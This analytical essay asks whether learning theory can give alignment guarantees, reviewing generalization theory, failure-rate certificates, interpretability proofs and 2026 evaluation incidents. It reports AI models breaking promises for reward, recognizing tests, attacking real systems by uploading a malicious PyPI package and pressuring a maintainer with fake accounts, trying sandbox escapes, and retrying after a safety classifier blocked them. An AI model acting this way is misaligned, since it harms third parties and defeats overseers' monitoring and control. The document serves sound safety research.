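*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes a similar sequence in an agent trained to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the grid in the others. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed for the top-left region by a fixed route that passed through the cheese if possible, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each stage its performance improved and its estimated learning coefficient rose.

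This is suggestive, but networks trained by gradient descent are not ideal Bayesian learners, and the formula for the error holds only in the limit of large samples. The theory also doesn't explain why accurate solutions with a small λ should exist for real data.

### A general theory and its assumptions

In May 2026, Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, proposed a theory that also covers networks whose features change during training. They follow the network's predictions instead of its parameters. Let g be the list of training errors, and let J_S and J_Q be the matrices that describe how the predictions on the training set and the test set respond to small changes in the parameters. With squared loss, up to a constant factor, gradient descent changes the two sets of predictions at the rates

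−J_S J_Sᵀ g and −J_Q J_Sᵀ g.

Both rates contain the product J_Sᵀ g. If it is zero for some pattern of training errors throughout training, that pattern never moves the parameters and can't affect any test prediction. Litman and Guo call the set of such patterns the reservoir and the remaining directions the signal channel.

For squared loss, a single matrix calculated along the training path provably converts the change in training predictions into the change in test predictions. In an experiment, the matrix J_S J_Sᵀ changed by up to 4.8 times its initial size, which is far outside the range of the linear theory. The calculated changes in test predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual changes and a relative error of 16.5%.

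When training uses small random batches, noise inside the signal channel partly cancels, while the effects of a real pattern add up steadily. After 10,000 steps of one unit each, a steady drift has moved 10,000 units, but a random walk has typically moved only about 100.

The first two results need no assumption about how the data arose, so they are very general. But they hold equally well for a network trained on random labels, which limits what they explain. The difference between good and bad generalization has to come from quantities that researchers can calculate only after following the training run. The result about noise needs statistical assumptions. One is that replacing training examples hardly changes the relevant part of the gradient. This assumption is a form of stability, and it is already close to what an explanation of generalization should establish.

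Litman and Guo attribute benign overfitting to noise in the reservoir. This doesn't seem to fit the linear example. Training never corrects errors in the reservoir, but the linear model fits every noisy label exactly, so its reservoir contains no noise by the end of training. The noise is harmless in the linear model because it is spread over a million weak directions. The reservoir explanation works better when training stops before the model has fitted the noise.

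The theory also leads to a new training rule. For each parameter, let μ be the average gradient over a batch of b examples and σ² its variance within the batch. The rule updates the parameter only if

μ² > σ²/(b − 1).

The rule makes an update only when a step based on the other examples in the batch would, on average, reduce the loss on an example left out. With μ = 0.1 and σ = 1, it skips the update for a batch of 33 and makes it for a batch of 129. On a small arithmetic task, a network trained this way reached 95% accuracy on held-out problems after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for a standard optimizer. Litman and Guo also fine-tuned a small language model on preference data, 30% of which they had reversed. The model's final accuracy was 64.1% with the new rule and 56.6% with the standard optimizer.

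These results are good evidence that the theory is useful in what Nagarajan calls the utilitarian sense, but weaker evidence that it explains why ordinary training works, since ordinary training doesn't use the rule. Litman and Guo say the rule trains on population risk without validation data, but the exact version requires batches that haven't influenced the current parameters. Such a batch is in effect a small held-out set, and training that reuses its data breaks the assumption.

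### Which traits spread during reinforcement learning?

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. The question here is which other habits the model acquires as its reward rises. Tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do, as Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) introduced a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

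A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), shows how such a calculation can work. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 for outputs that have a trait and 0 for the others, and let ω be the factor by which an update changes an output's probability. If T is the share of outputs with the trait, then

change in T = Cov(ω, s).

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones are long-winded, so 40% of all answers are long-winded. If an update makes correct answers 1.2 times as likely and wrong ones 0.8 times as likely, the long-winded share rises to 0.5 × 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 44%, even though the reward does not depend on length. In the paper's simulations, a trait spread differently in runs with identical reward curves, so the reward curve alone would not have revealed the difference.

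The equation is an identity, so it can't be wrong about a run that has already happened. It makes a prediction only when a theory specifies the covariance in advance. Van der Weij and colleagues, for example, predict that more varied training, with the amount of computation held fixed, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) defines a reward-seeking model as one that reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on it. Such a model can seek reward while behaving as intended, for instance by deciding not to rig a software test because the grader might notice.

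Training on a wider variety of environments could favor reward seeking over habits that help in only one environment. Suppose there is enough computation for 10,000 updates, split evenly among the environments. A habit that helps in only one environment has 1,000 chances to be reinforced if there are 10 environments, but only 10 chances if there are 1,000. Reward seeking could help in all of them, so it has 10,000 chances either way. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward seeking prevails with enough variety even if it starts out very rare, but the rarer it is at the start, the more variety is required.

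The experimental evidence is mixed, and much of it doesn't directly test the prediction. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that later reinforcement learning checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The two models' training differed in many ways, so both results could be right. Both experiments compared models with different amounts of reinforcement learning, but testing the prediction would require changing how varied the training is while keeping the amount fixed.

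### Why an accurate prediction is not a certificate

These theories predict typical values, such as an average error, a good learning rate or the expected spread of a trait. A certificate has to bound the error of one particular model, with a known chance of being wrong. Even the benign overfitting theorem, which holds with high probability, depends on the true covariance and noise level, and its constants are too loose to give a useful number.

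A long record of accurate predictions would not remove the difficulty. Suppose a theory predicts an error of 2% for the seabass model, and its predictions for 200 earlier networks were all within half a percentage point. The seabass model could still be an exception, perhaps because it is too narrow for the theory's approximations. If we treated the 200 networks as a random sample, we could use the exact binomial bound to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the theory misses by more than half a point on at most about 1.5% of such networks. But that guarantee would come from the 200 tests, as in any held-out certificate, and it would cover only networks drawn from the same population, which excludes the new kinds of model for which a theory would be most valuable.

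## Would an alignment guarantee need a certificate or an explanation?

An alignment guarantee is a justified statement that an AI system will not act against its intended aims under stated conditions. It is harder to support than a bound on a model's error rate in an ordinary task, such as counting fish, for three reasons. The harmful act may be very rare, the system may meet situations unlike those in its tests, and two systems that behave identically in every test may behave differently elsewhere. A certificate can deal with rare harm if someone can run enough tests. The other two problems require knowledge about the world or the system itself that test scores don't provide.

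### Harm that happens once in a million tasks

Suppose a system commits a harmful act with probability p on each task. If it commits none in n independent tests, we can use the exact binomial bound to certify, with confidence 1 − δ, that p is at most about ln(1/δ)/n. Certifying that p is at most one in a million with 95% confidence takes ln(20)/10⁻⁶, or about 3 million tests. If the test plan allows one failure, it takes about 4.7 million.

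In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. They are right to say "probably", because a car with exactly that failure rate would still drive a million miles without an intervention 37% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is lower, the car would have to drive three million miles without one.

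The compression bound requires many more examples. For an 80-bit safety judge that makes no training mistakes, the description adds 63.1 nats and the confidence term adds about 12.4, so certifying an error rate of one in a million takes about 75 million clean training examples. A judge whose adaptation takes 0.8 million bits to describe would need more than 550 billion.

Three million tests may be feasible when a program can check each answer in a second, but not when each test is a long project that an expert has to review. A failure probability p of one in a million may also be too high. Over N uses, the chance of at least one failure is at most Np. To keep this below 1% for a million uses, p has to be below one in a hundred million, and showing that takes 300 million tests without a failure. The ratio is the same at any scale, so the team would have to run 300 tests for every use it wanted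 to cover. Random testing is therefore impractical when a single failure would be a catastrophe.

An explanation can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose researchers understand a system well enough to know that it can fail only on requests with a certain property, and that one request in 10,000 has this property. They then need to show only that it fails on fewer than 1% of those requests, which takes about 300 tests without a failure instead of 3 million. The smaller number is enough only if the explanation is right, because they no longer test the other requests.

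Redundancy can achieve something similar. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two safeguards fail independently, each at most once in n cases, they fail together at most once in n² cases. Two safeguards that each miss one attack in a thousand would then both miss only one in a million, and a few thousand clean tests of each would be enough to support that figure. But independence is a claim about how the safeguards work. If half of the attacks that get past one also get past the other, perhaps because both learned from the same data, the combined rate is one in 2,000. Checking the one-in-a-million rate by testing alone would again take 3 million tests.

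### When the situations change

A certified failure rate applies to the distribution behind the tests. To see how much it can change, let D(z) be the probability of a situation z in testing and D′(z) its probability in use. Let ℓ(z) be 1 if the system fails in that situation and 0 if it doesn't. The difference between the two risks is

R_D′(h) − R_D(h) = Σ_z [D′(z) − D(z)] ℓ(z).

Situations that become rarer can only make this sum smaller. Each situation that becomes more common adds at most D′(z) − D(z), because ℓ(z) is never more than 1. Adding up these increases gives the total variation distance between the distributions, TV(D, D′), which is also the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Therefore

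R_D′(h) ≤ R_D(h) + TV(D, D′).

Suppose a system fails in situations that make up one in a million of its tests. After deployment, these situations become a thousand times more common and all others slightly rarer, so the failure rate rises to one in a thousand. The total variation distance between the test and deployment distributions is only 0.000999. Adding this to the test failure rate gives one in a thousand, so the inequality's bound equals the actual failure rate.

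The same shift would hardly affect ordinary accuracy, since a model with a 2% error rate could get no worse than 2.1%. But changing one request in a thousand is enough to make a rare failure a thousand times more frequent. Monitoring might also miss the shift, because only about ten of 10,000 new requests would come from the dangerous situations, and they wouldn't stand out unless someone already knew what to look for.

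A team could allow for a change in the distribution of situations by certifying a lower failure rate. If no situation becomes more than w times as common, the new risk is at most w times the old one. To keep the risk below one in a million when w is 1,000, the team would have to certify a rate of one in a billion, which takes 3 billion tests without a failure. No finite w is large enough if the new distribution includes situations that could not occur in the tests.

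Attackers cause this kind of shift on purpose by looking for inputs on which a system fails. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. In the extreme case, a developer could plant a backdoor whose trigger is a long random string. Random tests would practically never include the string, but anyone who knew it could make the system fail every time.

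Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming that the distribution will shift, partly because powerful AI will itself create new situations. Even driverless cars could do this, because other drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to them. A statistical certificate remains valid under such a shift only if someone can limit the shift, and that takes knowledge of the world rather than more tests of the model. An explanation could help us identify which shifts are harmless. For example, we should expect paraphrased dangerous requests to get past a chatbot that refuses them because of certain words, but not one that refuses them because of what they would lead to.

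### Equal test results, different behaviour

Another difficulty would remain even with unlimited tests. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can perform equally well on the training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and can therefore generalize differently. If two models give the same answer to every input the test distribution can produce, any held-out certificate will be the same for both, however large the sample.

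*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward seeking, an example that matters for alignment. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model is indistinguishable from one that does what its developers intend.

To tell them apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about the grader. They wrote thousands of articles, memos and other documents about a fictional situation, then trained one copy of the model on them and a second copy on documents describing the reverse. For example, one set described a grader that rewarded completing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, while the other set swapped these preferences. The researchers measured reward seeking by the difference in behaviour between the two copies. Setting the grader against another authority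 matters because a model that learned only what the grader likes might infer that users want the same thing.

They then gave the copies a coding task that required a forbidden tool and made them promise a supervisor not to use it. The models were early and late checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
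|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

If a team had tested only the late checkpoint that believed honesty pays, it would have found the model more honest than the early checkpoint, and a bound on the model's rate of broken promises would have been valid. But the same model broke its promise nearly ten times as often under the opposite belief.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports tests of the method on three models, each trained to please a different known authority (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). The method identified the right authority for all three on short programming problems, but it was slightly wrong about the model trained to please users on three other evaluations. The researchers also tested a model that another group had trained to cheat on its tasks. This model preferred the grader's coding style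 over that of other authorities by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

This is good evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader. The numbers are a less reliable measure of how the original model would behave, because the documents affected more than those beliefs. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often than before, probably because they mentioned honesty so much. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and a measurement of reward seeking may not generalize to other kinds.

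The method is between a test and an explanation. It identifies a cause of the behaviour by changing that cause, which is enough to predict what would happen if the grader changed, but it doesn't show how the model computes its choice. Asking the model directly is less reliable. When the prompt stated the grader's preference, some models identified the prompt as a test and chose whatever they predicted the evaluator wanted to see.

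A system that can recognize tests also makes the shift inequality useless. Given an equal mix of test situations and real ones, no system can tell which is which more than (1 + TV)/2 of the time, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. If a system is right 90% of the time, TV is at least 0.8, so even after a perfect test record the inequality can't guarantee a failure rate below 80% in use.

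### The case for certificates first

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that testing can't provide a strong guarantee, and conclude that we need a different kind of certificate. Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically what effects the system's outputs would have, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

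One of their examples is translating software from one programming language to another. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. A language model writes the translation and the verifier checks it. They also propose DNA synthesizers that provably can't produce certain pathogens.

At its best, this approach deals with all three difficulties. A proof covers every case in the world model, so rare cases need no special treatment. A change in distribution doesn't matter either, provided the world model includes the new situations. And if the verifier checks each output, the guarantee doesn't depend on why the AI produced it or on anyone understanding the AI. A translation from a reward-seeking model would be as safe as any other that passed the check.

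But the difficulties reappear in the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this bound is 99.9% for a thousand steps but only 37% for a million. Someone would also have to justify the value of ε, which could be as hard as certifying a rare failure directly.

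The specification is easiest to write for narrow tasks. A specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice would need a definition of harm and a detailed model of how people act on advice. Dalrymple and colleagues recognize that a simpler measure of harm may work in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system optimizes to minimize it.

Critics might say the world is too complicated for such a model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, which theirs at least makes explicit. This seems right. They also argue that if AI systems can plan reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. That is less convincing, because a system can do great damage without predicting the world well, and people may be unable to audit a model good enough for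 planning.

They leave some room for explanations too. They suggest that a rigorous theory of how deep networks generalize might justify extrapolating from limited tests to a wider range of situations. Their historical example supports this. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers gained a deeper theoretical understanding.

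### The case for explanations first

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that most alignment methods today change the data a model learns from, for instance by adding examples of good answers or human preferences between answers. The data shape the model's internal structure, and that structure determines what the model does in new situations. Developers control only the data, and nobody understands the other two steps well enough to predict the model's behavior. They think supporting a safety claim requires this understanding more than it requires further evaluations.

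They support this with singular learning theory, whose ideal learner prefers a simple solution to a more accurate but complicated one until it has enough data. In the earlier example, with learning coefficients of 50 and 120, it switches at about 168,000 examples. If the complicated solution is the intended behaviour and the simple one is a shortcut, a learner with less data than that settles on the shortcut, even though the training data correctly specify the intended behaviour. Human values have many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a shortcut that fits most of the data could well be simpler than the intended behaviour.

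The evidence that real training behaves this way is limited. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments in which small transformers first approached a simple solution and later switched to a more complicated one. But the simple solution generalized while the complicated one memorized the training tasks, so the experiments support the mechanism without showing that it favours misaligned solutions.

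The paper also considers the objection that trial and error will be enough, as it has been for making AI more capable. It answers with the history of the steam engine, which *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) tells in more detail. In 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Thermodynamics came decades later and explained how engines behave at higher temperatures and pressures. The analogy is reasonable, but it also supports the objection, since the committee came up with practical rules and tests without thermodynamics.

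Another objection is that nobody will ever understand large networks well enough. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that simple methods have already found meaningful structure inside language models, but concede that safety may require more understanding than we can achieve.

Explanations help most with hidden differences, because they concern what distinguishes two models with the same test results. Hoogland describes interpretability as a way to attribute a model's behaviour in new situations to the structures behind it. But an explanation can be incomplete. If it accounts for 99% of what a model does, someone still has to bound what happens in the other 1%, which is 10,000 times larger than a failure rate of one in a million.

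### Guarantees without a fixed distribution

Online learning, another branch of learning theory, drops the i.i.d. assumption. The learner meets one situation at a time, gives an answer and is then told the right answer. Suppose it starts with a finite class H of rules, one of which is always right. In each round it gives the answer that most of the remaining rules give, then discards the rules that were wrong. Every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner makes at most log₂|H| mistakes.

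That is 19 mistakes for a million rules, and 80 for the 2⁸⁰ possible settings of an 80-bit judge. The limit holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. If no rule is always right, some algorithms make at most a constant times √T more mistakes over T rounds than the best rule does.

No held-out test can handle distribution shift this well. But the theorem doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, and one of the 19 could be an irreversible decision. The learner also needs someone to notice each mistake and supply the right answer, which is difficult if the mistake is deceiving that person.

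A more cautious learner could ask a human whenever the remaining rules disagree. It would make no mistakes, but it might have to ask many questions. If each question eliminates half of the remaining rules, 20 questions are enough to narrow a million rules to one. Suppose instead that the class contains one basic rule and a million variants, each of which differs from it in a single situation. If the basic rule is right, each question eliminates only one variant, so the learner needs a million questions.

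The same class shows that a low mistake bound can mean little. A learner that follows the basic rule until it turns out to be wrong makes at most one mistake, but it makes that mistake on the exception, which could be the one situation where following the rule leads to disaster.

The best mistake bound that a learner can guarantee for a class is the class's Littlestone dimension, which can be hard to compute. It is 1 for the class just described, although log₂|H| is about 20. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, represent a language model's safe responses to forbidden requests as such a class. Under a common assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can approximate the Littlestone dimension of every class to within a constant factor. They conclude that we may be unable to predict how many mistakes a model will make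 when it should give a safe response.

This seems to limit the precision of a guarantee rather than rule one out. log₂|H| is always an upper bound on the dimension and is easy to compute, though it can be far too high. The hardness result also concerns the worst classes, so the dimension of a particular class may be easy to find.

Spelda and Stritecky see an advantage in the result, because attackers who don't know the safe responses can't predict the model's mistakes either. But attackers can keep trying prompts until one works, without predicting how many mistakes the model will make.

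### Does learning theory matter for alignment?

Some alignment researchers doubt that formal learning theory will help with any of this. In one forum discussion, a sceptic complained that existing theory doesn't explain why neural networks learn programs that generalize when they could just as well fit random labels. The sceptic thought an explanation would need some assumption about the real world, which theorists seemed reluctant to make. A defender of learning theory complained instead that the older theory had produced nothing to use in an argument that a system is aligned. Explaining the success of large networks seemed less important to the defender.

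The sceptic wanted an explanation, while the defender wanted something closer to a certificate. The defender hoped to get this from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents that can't model the whole world. It assumes only that some incomplete model is useful, such as one that predicts the weather without tracking every molecule. If acting on such a model would earn an agent a certain reward, the agent provably earns at least that much in the end.

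The sceptic accepted that this is a realistic assumption about the world and that the work might eventually help, but saw little progress so far. Like a mistake bound, a guarantee about how well an agent does in the end also allows disasters along the way.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a model

Explanations may help us produce certificates, because understanding how a network works may let us prove something about it without checking every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 151 very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each transformer receives four numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest.

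There are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all, which proves an average accuracy of 99.92%. The result needs no confidence level, because the researchers define the distribution as every input being equally likely and test every input instead of a sample. But the number of inputs grows so fast with the length of the list that four was the longest they could check.

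Inspecting the networks revealed a simple method. A network puts about 3.4 times as much attention on a number as on the number that is one less, then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Part of this understanding makes a much shorter proof possible. Because attention produces a weighted average, the network must get the input 12, 40, 7, 25 right if it gets certain simpler inputs right, such as 12, 40, 12, 25 and 7, 40, 7, 25. Each simpler input keeps the largest number, 40, and the last number, 25, and contains at most one other number. Checking all such simple inputs takes about four million times fewer operations than checking every input. Even shorter proofs use the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size to avoid checking the simple inputs one by one.

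| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention grows with size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because the explanation isn't perfectly accurate. Wherever a network departs from the simple method, the proof has to use a worst-case bound. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that followed the method more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using such proofs to test explanations, measuring an explanation's accuracy by the tightness of the bound and its simplicity by the length of the proof.

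A held-out test certifies average accuracy more tightly than these proofs do. If a network got eight of 10,000 random inputs wrong, we could certify an error below 0.15%, while the proof from simple inputs gives a bound of 4.7%. But the proof identifies particular inputs on which the network is certainly right. The network stays right on those inputs however common they become, so the proof helps with distribution shift. The proof also depends on the network's weights, so it could reveal a difference between two networks that no sample of their outputs had shown.

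### Limits of scale

Gross and colleagues say that accumulating small errors are a major obstacle. A network multiplies several matrices together. When they replaced each matrix with a simple approximation, the worst possible combination of the errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial. In practice the errors mostly cancel, but we can't use this in a proof unless we know why they cancel.

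Depth makes the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) explains how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a separate network that describes the activity in many layers of a model with a single list of features. If ε_l is the bound on the description's error at layer l, then

ε_l ≤ K·ε_(l−1) + τ,

where K is the most that a layer can magnify a difference in its input, and τ is the new error added at that layer. With K = 2 and τ = 0.01, the bound after ten layers is about 10, a thousand times the error of one layer.

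On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method gave useful bounds within a single layer but not for the whole model. Much of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron at once. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total effect on a neuron. Adding a penalty when training the crosscoder raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. Researchers may therefore be able to make descriptions of models easier to use in proofs, though a guarantee for the whole model is still far off.

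The descriptions can also be unreliable. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines the stand-in networks that researchers use to translate a layer's activity into readable features. In one example, slightly rewording a sentence about growing a pathogen changed its main features to ones about workplace culture, so an auditor relying on them would have let a dangerous request through.

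Ladner and Althoff used formal verification to bound the difference between a stand-in and the real layer for every combination of synonyms in a sentence. In GPT-2 the difference was substantial and grew in later layers. Retraining one stand-in with the verifier in mind reduced the bound by about 90%, but even then only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features provably persisted when the wording changed. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases. They had to verify each layer separately because current verifiers can't yet track a set of inputs through the whole model.

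## Why do critics say theory delivers neither for frontier systems?

GPT-2 is already hard to check with current verifiers. Frontier systems are the most capable AI systems of their time, together with their tools and settings. They are far larger than GPT-2, and developers let them work on their own for hours. In 2026, several posts on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, argued that learning theory has little to offer people who build or oversee such systems.

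Critics describe the history as a series of retreats. The random-label experiment of 2016 ended the hope of explaining generalization by the size of the model class, the 2019 result on uniform convergence ended the hope of explaining it with norm-based bounds, and theorists then settled for more modest questions. *Quick Paper Review* makes this complaint about learning mechanics, which offers no way to audit a particular network. After talking to engineers, the reviewer also concluded that academic theories of this kind had not helped them with language models. Toy models of how a network stores many features in few dimensions had arguably done more, since at least one frontier lab uses tools that grew out of them.

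*The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* goes further: it criticizes classical theory's assumptions, limits, metrics and objectives, and predicts that a useful replacement will build on singular learning theory. Some years earlier, *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* concluded that nobody had found a quantity that causes generalization, because every candidate fails under some experimental condition.

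These complaints are mostly about explanation, though the remark about auditing also concerns certificates. The 2016 and 2019 results can't show that theory fails to provide certificates, because a held-out bound doesn't depend on the model class. If theory does fail to certify frontier systems, the most likely cause is its assumptions.

### Two incidents from 2026

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 can be used to test the charge. Both involved capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data.

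In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models had attacked real systems during such exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated, despite clear evidence to the contrary.

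The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had deliberately left internet access on during its own exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious one, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

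### What a certificate has to hold fixed

If we treat the 43 runs as an independent held-out sample, the exact binomial bound certifies, at 95% confidence, that Mythos 5 takes unsanctioned action in at most about 34% of runs. This certificate is mathematically valid, but it covers only one model attempting one challenge, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. AISI no longer enables internet access by default, so the certificate would describe an outdated set-up.

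Lamb and colleagues set out similar conditions for the safety-judge certificates. A judge checks the answers of another model, the generator. The generator's weights, system prompt and decoding procedure (the rule for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities) must stay the same between certification and deployment, and so must the distribution of prompts. A change in any of these is a distribution shift, which Lamb and colleagues do not cover. The generator may still combine several models, and the sample may include long conversations and hostile prompts, as long as future conversations and attacks come from the same distribution.

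Frontier systems routinely violate these conditions. AISI discovered its incident on 28 July, and by 9 September Anthropic was already comparing Mythos 5 with two newer models. Users and attackers also adapt to these systems.

An agent can even adapt to a classifier that monitors it. When Anthropic replayed parts of the PyPI incident with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar. The next action the classifier sees therefore depends on its last decision, so a sample of actions recorded without the classifier would not represent the actions it sees in use.

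It is also unclear what to count as one example. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Each step depended on the ones before it, so the independent unit is the whole run, and even a very long transcript counts as only one example.

### A loss that measures the harm

A certificate also needs a loss that measures the harm people want to avoid, which an overall error rate often doesn't. If one in 100 of an agent's actions is dangerous, a judge that approves everything has an error rate of 1% but misses every dangerous action. Separately certifying the share of dangerous actions that the judge misses would solve this problem, but it would require collecting enough dangerous examples.

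Labelling those examples is harder for agents than for chatbots. Lamb and colleagues assume that the correct label depends only on the prompt and the response, which is reasonable for an answer about explosives. But uploading a malicious package is harmless in a sealed simulation and harmful on the real internet, and the transcript may not show which one the agent was in. Anthropic had this problem in another of the incidents, where its monitor seems to have detected the harm only because the model's output mentioned it.

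### One model, very different failure rates

After the incidents, both organisations built simulated tests of similar behaviour, which bear on how much the choice of test distribution matters in practice. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used 100 varied cybersecurity scenarios. Anthropic recreated several incidents, including one in which OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

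| Test | Behaviour counted | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's original challenge, real internet | Unsanctioned action affecting real people or organisations | 21% | – |
| AISI's 100 simulated scenarios | Trying to deliver malicious code to an outside target | 60% | 0.3% |
| Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag exercise | At least one severely harmful action | 82% | 33% |
| Anthropic's simulated coding tasks | Trying to get out of the sandbox | 59% | 0% |
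| Anthropic's simplified Hugging Face attack | Attacking the simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because they measure different behaviours, and Anthropic's simulations actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. Still, someone who had certified Mythos 5 on the last test alone would have had a reassuring result that was useless for predicting the others. The models' ranking also changes between tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than Mythos 5 did (in 70% of runs), but took severely harmful actions less often in the capture-the-flag runs (27%).

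Ordinary logs would have been even more misleading. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found only the four incidents, which comprised seven runs, or about one in 69 million. The rate is so low because hardly any of those transcripts combined an open internet connection with a task that had no legitimate solution. In the simulated exercise, which had something like this combination, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful most of the time.

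Critics are right that theory does not provide certificates for frontier systems as a whole, but the obstacle is sampling rather than a flaw in the theorems. Nobody can draw a random sample from the situations a new agent will meet over the coming months. Anthropic describes building alignment tests that represent a system's behaviour in deployment as an open research problem, and a tighter bound would not help solve it.

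### Predicting what a trained model will do

An explanation could make up for an unrepresentative sample if it predicted how training carries over to new situations. For Mythos 5, it would have had to predict how the model behaves when the instructions describe a simulation, the evidence points to the real internet, and the task can't be solved as intended.

No existing theory comes close to certifying or explaining how frontier systems generalize. Learning mechanics predicts aggregate quantities such as loss, which don't determine whether a model will attack a stranger's software project. Even researchers sympathetic to singular learning theory concede that it shows how very large models could generalize but not why ordinary training makes them do so. Work on which traits spread during reinforcement learning addresses a more relevant question, but its equation predicts nothing until someone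 can say in advance which traits will correlate with reward.

One of Anthropic's release decisions shows the consequences of this gap. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. Anthropic had little evidence that these tasks would help and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and it was not confident that it could predict their wider effects. The version trained without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable, and is now reasonably confident that this was a mistake.

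The later investigation produced some useful evidence about causes. Anthropic took a checkpoint from halfway through reinforcement learning and trained another copy from it with a broader set of alignment tasks. It then graded how far each model twisted evidence to justify its preferred action, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The checkpoint averaged 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the copy trained on the broader tasks averaged 2.8. In another experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat for reward. That version carried out the simulated Hugging Face attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did so.

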